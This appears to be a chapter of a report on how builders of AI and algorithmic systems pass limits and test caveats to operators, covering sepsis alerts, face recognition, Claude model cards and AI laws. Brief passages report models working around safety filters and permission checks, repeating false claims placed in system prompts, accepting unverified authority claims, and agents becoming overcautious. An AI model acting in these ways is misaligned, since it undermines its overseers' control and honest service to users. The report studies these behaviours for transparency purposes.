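Dutta and colleagues' study was a silent test. The model scored every adult patient for more than five months, but clinicians did not see the scores. The researchers then compared the scores with the patients' outcomes. A hospital that does this learns which threshold suits its patients, how many alerts its staff would get, and how often its laboratory returns a blood count within the first hour. Epic could not have put these answers in a brief, because they depend on the hospital. A silent test can also uncover problems the builder does not know about, such as a local laboratory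 value connected to the wrong input.

Hospitals should ideally run the test before switching on the alerts. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if doctors order cultures and give antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, so a false alarm can look like a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results because their hospitals were already using the alerts, though sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived.

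A silent test cannot show whether the alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested a benefit from the Epic model. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower after the hospital introduced alerts. But staff who look harder for sepsis may also record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if no more patients survived.

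Epic now agrees that hospitals should test locally. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the company said this matches the guidance it gives customers, and that Patel's review mostly covered its older models. But a small hospital may struggle to follow the advice. In Dutta's study, the two smallest hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases in more than five months. With so few cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% could easily be off by 10 percentage points in either direction. A small hospital may also have no one to do the analysis. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, but warned that more complex models might be too hard for hospitals to test. It argued that builders would then have to publish more about how and where they had tested their models, or share the data and code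 on request.

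## Face recognition in police forces and shops

Epic left each hospital to choose its own alert threshold within a recommended range. Face recognition software has a similar setting, and Amazon told police which value to use, but a sheriff's office in Oregon said it used no threshold. Vendors also warned a US pharmacy chain, and Michigan's state police warned detectives in Detroit. In all three cases somebody had stated a limit, but the people who acted on the results either never received it or did not follow it.

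### How a match threshold works

Police usually start with a photo of an unknown person, called the probe, and search a gallery of known people. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) describes how the search works. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares the probe with every photo in the gallery, and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator can set a threshold, so that only photos with a high enough score appear, or ask for a fixed number of the closest photos, however low their scores. A list of fixed length contains candidates even when the person is not in the gallery. According to an affidavit published by NACDL (2019), a US association of defence lawyers, New York's police system listed 200 or more candidates per search, and each agency's settings determined whether users saw the scores.

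As with the sepsis score, a lower threshold finds more true cases but also raises more false alarms. In face recognition, a larger gallery also produces more false alarms, because the expected number of false matches in a search is the chance that two strangers match multiplied by the number of photos in the gallery. The error rates in this example are invented.

| Threshold | Chance that two strangers match | False matches, 1,000 photos | False matches, 100,000 photos | False matches, 10 million photos |
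|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |

At the low threshold, the software wrongly matches 1 in every 100,000 pairs of strangers, so a search of 10 million photos returns about 100 wrong people.

Real systems show the same pattern. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The ACLU got 28 false matches from 535 searches, according to Amazon's response, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99 or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*. Because each search compared one face with all 25,000 photos, that is roughly one error in 480,000 comparisons, but one in 19 searches.

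The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) has better figures on the effect of the threshold. The laboratory tested the software behind Britain's Police National Database on a gallery of about 180,000 photos, using 3,914 searches for people who were not in it. At a threshold of 0.9, no search produced a false match. At 0.8, false matches occurred in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. Michigan's police searched a gallery of 49 million photos in the Detroit case. If errors per comparison stayed the same, a search for a Black woman in a gallery that size, at the 0.8 threshold, would produce an average of nearly 30 false matches.

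The higher threshold makes the software miss more people who are in the gallery. At 0.9, it returned the right person as its top match in 91.9% of searches for these people, compared with 99.9% when the laboratory applied no threshold. The test photos were mostly sharp and well posed, so a police force searching with blurry camera footage should not expect results this good.

### Amazon's advice and the sheriff's office

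Rekognition's default threshold was 80%. On its page about the setting, AWS (Amazon's cloud computing business) recommends 99% where accuracy is important, such as in law enforcement, and leaves the choice to the customer.

Amazon repeated this advice after the ACLU's test, arguing that the ACLU had set the threshold too low. Amazon ran its own test against a gallery 30 times as large and reported no misidentifications, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Amazon was testing its own product, but the result fits the British figures, and the advice seems sound.

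The Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon used Rekognition to compare suspects with mugshots. When reporters asked whether it followed the advice to use a 99% threshold, its spokesperson told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." Every search gave deputies five possible matches, even when the scores were far below 99%, and the screen did not show the scores, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Daily Herald. Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies* reports that more than 150 officers ran over 1,000 searches in one year and that police credited the system with dozens of arrests.

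Amazon knew the limit and had published it. It is unclear from the spokesperson's answer whether the office had read the advice and rejected it or had never taken it in, so the loss could have happened at either of the last two of the four stages. For the deputies, the loss came earlier, because nobody had passed the scores on to them. Business Insider reports that Amazon told the Post police could search with an artist's sketch if they paid "close attention to the confidence of any matches". The deputies could not do this without seeing the scores.

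The sheriff's office was helping Amazon refine the system, so lack of contact does not explain the failure. By contrast, the builder of a downloadable model such as Whisper may never hear from its operators.

Amazon's advice on thresholds was less settled than its criticism of the ACLU suggests. *About Face*, a critical timeline by the Project On Government Oversight, notes that an Amazon spokesperson recommended at least 95% for police on the same day the company's blog recommended 99%. Amazon's documentation also allowed lower thresholds when a larger set of candidates would help, such as in a search for a missing person. An anonymous source told Gizmodo that the sheriff's office used the software in cases from theft to homicide, which goes well beyond missing-person searches. Amazon revised its guidelines only after the Post's questions, adding that officers should review every match themselves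 before detaining anyone and should not act on the search alone.

People can also mistake a system's scores for accuracy rates. In 2017, Route Fifty reported that the Oregon system identified suspects "with no less than 80 percent accuracy", which was probably a misreading of the default threshold. King explains that a similarity score is not a direct measure of statistical confidence. A threshold of 80% does not mean that four out of five matches are correct, just as the sepsis model's AUROC of 0.87 did not mean that it was right 87% of the time.

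### Rite Aid's shops

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The system compared everyone who came in with a gallery of at least tens of thousands of people, and alerted staff on their phones when a match score passed the threshold. Most shoppers are not in such a gallery, so even a low error rate can make most alerts false, as with sepsis alerts.

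The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. Its complaint (FTC, 2023) alleged that the company's face recognition system had produced thousands of false matches, and that one photo had set off over 900 alerts in five days at more than 130 shops across the country. Rite Aid told Alder, of the HIPAA Journal, that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations, and said they concerned a pilot in a limited number of shops, which it had ended more than three years earlier.

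Rite Aid's two vendors gave it limited warning that their face recognition could make mistakes. One vendor's contract offered no warranty "as to the accuracy and reliability" of its software and disclaimed responsibility for misidentifications. The other's alerts labeled each match "PROBABLE" and added, "Discretion is advised." The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never asked the first vendor whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, and neither sought nor received such information from the second. Rite Aid also ran a pilot without measuring the rate of false alerts.

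The contract specified who would pay for an error, but not how often a shop manager should expect one or which customers the software was most likely to misidentify. The complaint does not make clear whether the vendors had test results on either question. If they did, Rite Aid did not get them because it did not ask and the vendors did not volunteer them; otherwise, there was no evaluation caveat to pass on.

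Some of the vendors' advice was much more useful. The first vendor told Rite Aid that photo quality was "extremely important" and that a person's entry in the gallery was "not useful" without a good photo. Rite Aid turned this into a policy that required photos with even lighting, visible ears and no glasses. The warning failed only at the last of the four stages, when staff had to act on it. Rite Aid also trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the FTC alleged that they regularly added dark or blurry pictures.

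Staff in the shops knew less than head office. Their alerts generally left out the score, and their training materials mentioned false matches briefly or not at all. The most common instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to do this only if they believed the match. They could compare the two photos, but nobody had trained them to do so. In one case the system matched a Black woman to a photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before realising the mistake.

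Head office also lacked information from stores. Over eight months, staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts, so Rite Aid could not calculate how often the system was wrong.

The case ended with FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), in which Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It banned the company from using face recognition in its shops for five years and required it to delete the photos and any algorithms derived from them. Several other terms deal with how knowledge reaches the people who need it, and apply to any biometric surveillance system the company may still use:

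- Rite Aid must test the system before use and every year, under conditions like those in its shops.
- Its contracts must oblige vendors to supply all the information it needs to assess the risks.
- Staff must have yearly training on the system's known limitations and on how to judge whether a match is wrong.
- Staff must record whether each result was accurate and what they did about it.

Under these terms, Rite Aid may not use a system without reliable scientific evidence that its results are likely to be accurate, so a disclaimer is no longer enough. The company had filed for bankruptcy two months before the FTC sued, so the order may matter more as a model for other operators.

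### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018, someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security camera recorded the thief, but a baseball cap and shadows partly hid the face. Detroit's police sent the pictures to the Michigan State Police, who searched about 49 million photos using a product from an integrator, DataWorks Plus. The product ran matching algorithms from two other companies.

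King, whom Robert Williams's lawyers hired as an expert, reconstructed the search from police records and testimony. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates, as it did in every search that found any. An expired driving licence photo of Williams came ninth on one list, and the other list did not include him. His current photo was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list. A search of a separate FBI system returned nobody. The state analyst picked Williams's expired photo by eye, but recorded that the probe image was poor and that the ears, hairline, chin and several other features were hidden. A supervisor approved the choice within four minutes.

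The state police then sent Detroit a report naming Williams. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed for Williams, the report was marked "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD ONLY" in red and warned that it was "not probable cause to arrest". The City of Detroit admitted in its *Defendants' Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2023) that the report carried the warning, that it gave neither a score nor any other candidates, and that Detroit police had not asked for them.

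A detective then showed six photos to a security contractor who, King writes, had watched the video but never seen the thief in person. She chose Williams. The ACLU alleges that the detective's request for an arrest warrant described the search result as "a hit" and did not mention that the image was poor. The city denied this account. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and, according to the complaint, held him for about 30 hours. Days later the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

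The general warning reached Detroit word for word, unlike the AI licences that developers dropped between Hugging Face and GitHub. The police failed to act on it, or perhaps to understand it. It called for further investigation, and a detective could have thought that a line-up counted. But the software had picked Williams because he resembled the man in the picture, and a contractor working from the same footage was likely to notice the same resemblance, so her choice added almost no independent evidence.

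The state police did not pass on some of the more specific knowledge. A detective who read only the report could not see the 485 other photos on the two lists. A note that the chosen photo was ninth on one list and absent from the other would probably have been harder to ignore than a sentence that appears on every report, though nobody has tested this.

### The 2024 settlement

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to change its rules, without admitting liability (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The terms are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Police may no longer arrest someone or request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. They need other reliable evidence, and must have some before they hold the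 line-up. Only a witness who saw the suspect in person may take part, and the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect.

The settlement also makes it harder to skip the warning. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off each lead, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest or warrant request that follows. The lead report must go with the warrant request, so the magistrate sees the caveats too. The report must list whatever makes the image unreliable, such as poor light or a hidden face, and give the number and dates of other photos of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, that would have drawn attention to the current licence photo that the search had failed to return. The printed form still has no space for the similarity score or the candidate's rank.

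Detroit had already tried a written warning. The ACLU of Maryland quotes a 2019 policy under which a result "is not to be considered a positive identification". A police captain quoted in a filing held by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse said the Williams case predated the city's policy, which had since added checks by a second analyst and a supervisor. Williams's lawyers alleged that some of the rules were already in force when the detective took over the case, but the city denied this.

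### Whether police now follow the warnings

Recent evidence is much better on the software than on the officers who use it. The National Physical Laboratory's 2025 test gives British police error rates for the version of the software they use, by threshold and by group, which is far more informative than a general warning. But the study did not cover officers' checks of the results, so its figures cannot show whether officers heed such information.

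Lawsuits are a poor measure of how often false face recognition matches lead to wrongful arrests, because most searches never reach a court. The ACLU of Maryland counted at least six lawsuits in the United States by 2024 that alleged such arrests, three of them from Detroit. These cases suggest that the problem was not confined to one investigation.

The settlement required Detroit to audit every arrest and warrant that followed a face recognition lead, and to check whether there was independent evidence. This is the right kind of count, but it covers only cases up to August 2023, before the new rules. It could serve as a baseline for measuring compliance. The police must also report confirmed violations to a civilian board every week, but these reports miss violations that nobody notices. Repeating the audit on cases since 2024 would be a better test of compliance.

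### Warnings in text and limits in the product

Amazon argued that users had ignored clear advice. The argument has some merit, since the company had published the 99% figure and the sheriff's office could have applied it. Vendors also cannot supervise every search, and a police force has its own duty to check evidence before making an arrest.

But Amazon also chose the default threshold for its face recognition functions, which was 80%. In a statement printed in Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*, the company called 80% acceptable for photos of hot dogs and chairs but not for identifying individuals. Customers who never opened the documentation therefore got a setting that Amazon considered wrong for police work. Amazon could have reached these customers by starting police accounts at 99%, displaying the score with every match, and asking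 for a reason before anyone lowered the threshold.

A strict default also has drawbacks. In the British test, a threshold of 0.9 found 98% of the Asian people in the gallery but only 87% of the Black people, so a fixed threshold can miss some groups more often than others. Someone looking for a missing child may reasonably accept many false candidates to avoid missing the right one. King also points out that the same score means different things in different algorithms, so an integrator that replaces one algorithm with another has to set the threshold again.

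A threshold also does not control what people do with a result. Rite Aid chose one with its vendors, and its system still produced thousands of false alerts. In Detroit, a default threshold could have shortened the candidate list or left it empty, but it could not have stopped a detective from treating a weak line-up as confirmation. Preventing that took a rule about arrests, and supervisors who must refuse to sign when the other evidence is missing.

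## General-purpose models sold through an interface

Amazon ran Rekognition on its own computers, so it could have changed the default threshold for every police customer at once. Large AI laboratories have the same power over their general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work from written instructions. A customer's software sends requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API), so the builder can add a limit or fix a fault without waiting for anyone to download a new file. But changing the model can also make the operator's notes on it out of date.

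### What a business gets

A business that builds on one of these models gets access to it, developer documentation, a usage policy and a public system card. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a typical example. Developers pay $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they send and $40 per million the model generates, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. The documentation explains the settings, and the usage policy lists forbidden uses and sets conditions for high-risk ones.

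These documents have to serve every customer, so they can't cover the product that a particular business will build. The business writes its own system prompt (the instructions its software sends with every conversation) and decides which data and tools the model can use. If it sells the product, it is an integrator, and its customers may never see anything the laboratory wrote.

### What a test result applies to

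A result in a system card describes one version of a model, with particular settings and safeguards. An operator that changes any of these may get different behaviour.

Builders save copies of a model as it changes during training. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its results come from the final copies unless the card specifies otherwise. Outside testers worked with various earlier and later copies, some without safety training.

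Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has extra filters that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos, which only approved customers can use, has looser ones. A test of Mythos therefore gives a better idea of what the underlying model can do, and a test of Fable is closer to what most customers get. In most of Anthropic's own applications, when a filter flags a cybersecurity question to Fable 5.2, an older model called Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the results in the Fable card do not describe that answer.

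The system prompt also changes results. In Anthropic's standard safety tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. A business that uses the API writes its own system prompt, so it may not get the better result.

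One of the settings, effort, controls how much reasoning the model generates before it replies. The product page gives Fable 5.2 a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, at the "xhigh" level. The default is one level lower, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*. The difference in score is probably small, since "xhigh" raised scores only slightly on the company's internal programming tests. A customer who chose "low" or "medium" to save money would be further from the published result, and the guide warns that the model is more likely to stop before finishing a task at those levels.

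### Three caveats in other documents

An operator may read the documentation or the product page but not the system card, which is over 200 pages long. To illustrate what such a reader might miss, the table below compares one item of each kind from the September card with what appears about it in Anthropic's prompting guide and product page.

| Item in the September card | Prompting guide | Product page |
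|---|---|---|
| Known failure mode: the model more often goes along with a system prompt that tells it to state something false, if the harm seems low | Not among the ten topics listed | Not mentioned |
| Evaluation caveat: the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests | Not among the ten topics listed | Not mentioned |
| Intended-use limit: safeguards block some work in biology and cybersecurity, including some legitimate work | Has a section on refusals | Explained, with a note that API customers must set up the switch to another model themselves |

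The comparison is imperfect because the card covers version 5.1 and the other two pages cover 5.2, and the failure mode may have become rarer between versions. A developer might also find a warning about it under another heading in the guide, or in Anthropic's general advice on prompting. Three hand-picked items from one company can't show how often such losses happen.

The use limit is the easiest to find, perhaps because a blocked request interrupts the customer's software, so developers notice it and ask for help. Nobody may notice when a shop's system prompt contains a false claim about a vitamin and the model repeats it to shoppers. Builders may therefore document problems that produce complaints more thoroughly than others.

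The guide is better than the card in that it tells developers what to do. For example, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn with a list of remaining work, and the guide supplies text to add to the system prompt to prevent this. This is the kind of advice that the interns in Chicago most often succeeded in passing on to each other. The guide could reasonably include a similar entry about false claims, such as "Check the facts in your system prompt, because the model may repeat an error."

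Many customers buy the model from a cloud company instead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5.2, but the product page lists a faster mode for Google's and Microsoft's services and not for Amazon's. Each reseller can also write its own description of a model, and that summary can reverse the original meaning, as Microsoft's page on Whisper shows.

### A test of chatbots on voting questions

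A dispute before the US midterm elections in November 2026 concerned the difference between an API and a consumer product. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test of seven AI services, using questions people commonly type into Google. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

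McQue (2026) covered the findings for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes Anthropic's reply. A spokesperson said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of their work through an API. The nonprofit answered that it had separately compared Claude's API and web responses and found them comparable.

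Anthropic's objection is plausible in general, since it found in its own tests that the instructions on claude.ai affected responses to harmful requests. But those instructions may do little for a question about a registration deadline, which is not a harmful request. The nonprofit's comparison is more direct evidence, though Bot Mutiny gives no figures for it. Gardner's announcement names the services but not the model versions or settings, so a developer can't tell whether the error rates apply to the version they use. Anthropic could help settle the matter by publishing error rates for the same questions on both routes.

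If Anthropic is right, the test overstated the errors that people saw on claude.ai, but it may have been a fair warning to businesses. A local newspaper that built a voting guide on the API without adding safeguards would have had the weaker version. Anthropic's defence implies that operators need to supply their own protections for election questions. That intended-use limit would have been more useful to the newspaper in the documentation than in a reply to a journalist.

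Anthropic also said it had recently updated the default instructions on claude.ai to improve responses when people ask for voting advice. NPR had found that Claude and three other chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates, but listed some after a user claimed to be in a hurry. An operator with its own system prompt would have to learn that a similar change was needed and then make it.

Builders may know less about their customers' products than about their own. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations and found that 0.51% of those in the United States were about elections or voting. By Election Day the share had risen to more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Both figures are for claude.ai, so Anthropic can't use them to work out how often voters put the same questions to a newspaper's chatbot,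 or what that chatbot answered.

### An emergency call centre

Information can also be lost when an integrator sells a finished product to an operator. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a 911 emergency call centre in Ohio that introduced automatic translation for text messages in 55 languages. A software company supplied the tool and advertised that it used Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The company had given the staff in charge no evaluation data, and the staff said that Microsoft did not provide access to the underlying model or its training data.

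Two people who work with refugees tested the tool in their own languages, and both found problems. It was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, a formal variety people rarely use in texts. It could read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most Nepali speakers in the area text in Latin letters. The dispatcher sees both the original message and the translation but usually can't read the original. The sender is not told that a machine is translating.

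Somebody evidently knew about the Arabic limit, since the researchers learned of it during their visit. But listing "Arabic" as a supported language doesn't convey it. A useful description would include the variety and the script, along with advice that the centre try the tool with real messages from local residents before relying on it.

The case is limited as evidence because it concerns only one call centre. Court and colleagues also could not establish exactly what kind of model the tool uses, so the model may not be a general-purpose one. The centre also prefers voice calls, for which the city provides human interpreters. But the tool is meant for situations in which calling may be unsafe, and a person may then have no better way to get help.

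### What builders disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 kinds of information they could make public. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

The index's findings on testing are more relevant to an operator than much of what it measures, such as the energy a company used in training, which an operator has little use for. Most companies published results on what their models can do and what risks they pose, but often gave too little detail about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model may answer a question it has already seen better than a similar new one, so an operator whose tasks are new to the model could see worse results than the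 published score suggests.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best. The top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78, compared with 36 for a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Business customers may ask more questions or insist on answers before they buy. But Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also classify as business-focused, was in the middle group. The top three had prepared their own reports for the index, and companies that did so scored considerably higher, so part of their lead may reflect the effort they put into the index.

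The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates how much companies have cut back on disclosure. The researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added companies they had not scored before. They also collected the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, whereas every company submitted a report in 2024. Some of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

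The index also covers only public information. A large customer may get more under a confidential contract, but a small business that signs up online probably has to rely on what is public.

### What developers do about safety

Better documents will not help much if developers choose a model without considering safety. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) is a study of people who build software on models that others have trained. Gao, Lin and colleagues interviewed 18 developers, surveyed another 86, and compared the developers' concerns with 874 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems have caused problems.

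Developers were generally well aware of safety concerns, including biased outputs, data leaks and misuse, but they often addressed them inadequately, especially while preparing a project and choosing a model. A system card would be most useful at that stage, because changing models is easier before the product exists. The developers' main difficulty was a lack of concrete guidance and policies, and they also mentioned poor documentation and gaps in their own knowledge.

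In terms of the four stages, some of this is a failure to act on information that developers already have. Winecoff and Bogen's review described a similar gap between concern and action. However, a developer may be well aware that models can be biased without knowing how a particular model fails.

The people in the study may not be typical. Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people, 13 from the 667 Hugging Face users they contacted and five found through personal contacts. Those who agreed may care more about safety than most. The survey recruited through a website for paid research participants, and 47% of its respondents had only one or two years of experience with deep learning. Many participants probably worked with downloaded models rather than an API. The incident reports can show what went wrong, but they are unlikely to record what the developers had read beforehand.

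### What builders withhold

Some knowledge never reaches operators because the builder decides to keep it private. In the September system card, Anthropic raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its builder did not intend) from very low to low. The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It refers readers to an August 2026 risk report, but the public file's name marks it as redacted.

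An operator with only the public version can't tell how much the missing passages matter. If those passages included examples of weak monitoring, even a careful reading would leave the operator with too favourable a picture.

Anthropic reports in the card that its monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It found no cases of long-term strategic deception. The monitoring may have missed some cases, so the true numbers could be higher. Missed cases would matter more to a company that lets the model run programs and change files without supervision than to a shop that uses it to write product descriptions.

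There can be good reasons to withhold details about monitoring. A detailed account of what a monitoring system missed could help people, or future models trained on the text, to evade it. Similarly, Fable's filters are meant to stop people from using the model to develop biological weapons or attack public infrastructure, and a list of the requests that get past them would help anyone who wanted to do either.

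Companies also withhold information from competitors. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the size, design, training data and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed. Most operators can manage without knowing the size or design, but some need to know about the training data. An employer, for example, can't find out whether a hiring tool was trained on data about people like those applying.

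In June 2026, Anthropic went further and hid a safeguard's effects from users. The original card for Fable 5 described measures that made the model less effective at helping to develop advanced language models. Unlike the filters for biology and cybersecurity, "these safeguards will not be visible to the user." Anthropic said that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and that enforcing the rule this way would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

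A customer who tested Fable 5 on that kind of work could not have known whether a poor answer reflected the model's ability or the safeguard. The card disclosed that the safeguard existed, but the customer could not tell from it which answers were affected. Anthropic soon replaced the safeguard. Its changelog dated June 11, two days after the card came out, mentions that an earlier version had described the initial safeguards. According to a copy of the revised text, Anthropic's *claude fable 5*, the new safeguard instead switches to an Opus model and no longer differs in kind from the others.

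Outside testers can partly resolve the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reports that the findings were consistent with its own view that the model poses a low risk in automated AI research. A tester with access to sensitive material could publish a judgement without the details. Operators would then know roughly how far to trust the builder's claims, but not which failures to look for in their own products.

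### When the model changes

A company that downloads Whisper can keep the same file for years, but one that uses a model through an API depends on the builder to keep that version available. New versions come quickly. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and the card for 5.1 on September 1. It launched 5.2 on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The silent test of the sepsis model in Massachusetts took more than five months, so an operator that started an equally long test of Fable 5 on the day of its release would have finished after 5.2 came out.

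The update from 5.1 to 5.2 is a documented case of an operator's knowledge going out of date. The effort levels kept their names, but Anthropic warns that the amount of reasoning at each level can differ between models. It advises developers to repeat their tests instead of keeping the setting they chose for 5.1. In Anthropic's own tests, 5.2 at "low" scored close to 5.1 at higher levels. A developer who found "low" inadequate on 5.1 might therefore be paying for more effort than the task needs on 5.2.

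The guide also tells developers to review system prompts written for 5.1, and includes advice for agents that have become too cautious and ask for unnecessary approvals. It warns that a stored conversation may fail with an error if the developer edits its earlier instructions and then resumes it with 5.2. That error is easy to notice, but an unsuitable effort setting or an outdated instruction may keep costing money or making answers worse without anyone finding out why.

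A newer version can also improve in some respects and get worse in others. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, but somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. Suppose a company had tested Opus 5 as a staff assistant and found that it refused to release records to people who merely claimed to be managers. The company could not safely assume that Mythos 5.1 would do the same, even though the newer model did better on many other tests.

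Operators can prepare for updates by keeping their own test cases and running them on each new version. This takes staff and money, but much less than starting again each time. Builders can help by describing the changes separately. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, concentrates on what is new because Mowshowitz has already reviewed many such cards. An operator with a working product needs a similar focus on what has changed. The prompting guide for 5.2 partly meets this need by starting with a list of problems a developer might observe and linking each to a remedy.

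That list reaches only the people who use the API directly. A hospital or bank that buys a finished product may not know which model version it contains, and the integrator may switch to a new one without telling them. Unless the contract requires notice, the operator could keep relying on its tests of a model it no longer uses.

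## Laws that say what builders must tell operators

A small clinic or shop often has to accept the vendor's standard terms. Three laws aim to guarantee operators a minimum of information: the European Union's AI Act, a US rule for hospital record systems known as HTI-1, and an AI law in Colorado.

Few of these duties apply in early December 2026. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest. The US government has repealed the relevant part of HTI-1, effective December 28. Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect, and a narrower replacement starts on January 1, 2027.

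The table sorts the contents of each law by the three kinds of knowledge. The AI Act has two columns because it treats finished systems separately from the general-purpose models inside them.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | US: HTI-1 | Colorado: 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | Circumstances that could endanger health, safety or rights, including foreseeable misuse | A general account of limitations | Known risks and limitations | Known limitations |
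| Evaluation caveats | Expected accuracy and what could change it | No item on test results | Results on the vendor's own data and on outside data | Categories of training data |
| Intended-use limits | Purpose, and how people should oversee the system | Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Intended use, patients and users, and uses to avoid | Intended uses and instructions |
| Who receives them | Operators | Integrators | Users of the record system | Operators |
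| Updates | Must cover planned changes; no fixed schedule | Builder must keep them current | Vendor must review and update them | Repealed law's 90-day deadline for reporting discrimination risks is gone |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | The same | Loss of certification | $20,000 per violation |
| Status in December 2026 | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 | In force | Ends December 28, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 |

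### High-risk systems in Europe

Article 13 of the AI Act requires instructions for use to accompany every high-risk system. These systems include tools that screen job applicants, score people for credit or identify them by their faces, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The company that sells the system under its own name must write the instructions, so an integrator that sells a hiring tool built on another company's language model has the full duty.

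The article requires builders to tell operators what accuracy to expect, how they measured it and which known circumstances could change it. A face recognition vendor that knew blurry pictures raised its system's error rate would have to tell operators. A contract that only disclaims accuracy, like the one Rite Aid signed, would not be enough.

Some items, including results for particular groups of people, are required only when appropriate, so a builder has some room to leave them out. The instructions must also be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and it is hard to be both concise and complete about a complicated system.

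Article 26 of the Act addresses the last of the four stages of loss. It requires operators to follow the builder's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. A company that ignored a 99% match threshold in those instructions could face a fine. An operator that has reason to think even correct use is dangerous must stop using the system and tell the builder and the authorities.

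However, a duty to follow instructions does little good if the instructions are vague or too numerous. An inspector can check whether an operator set a threshold to 99%, but not whether it obeyed "Discretion is advised", the phrase on one vendor's alerts at Rite Aid. A builder worried about liability might also include so many warnings that no operator could follow them all.

Article 13 has no timetable for updating the instructions, which must describe changes that the builder planned before the sale. Under other articles, the builder must keep monitoring the system and tell operators if it finds the system breaks the Act's rules. Operators could wait much longer to learn of a newly discovered weakness that breaks no rule.

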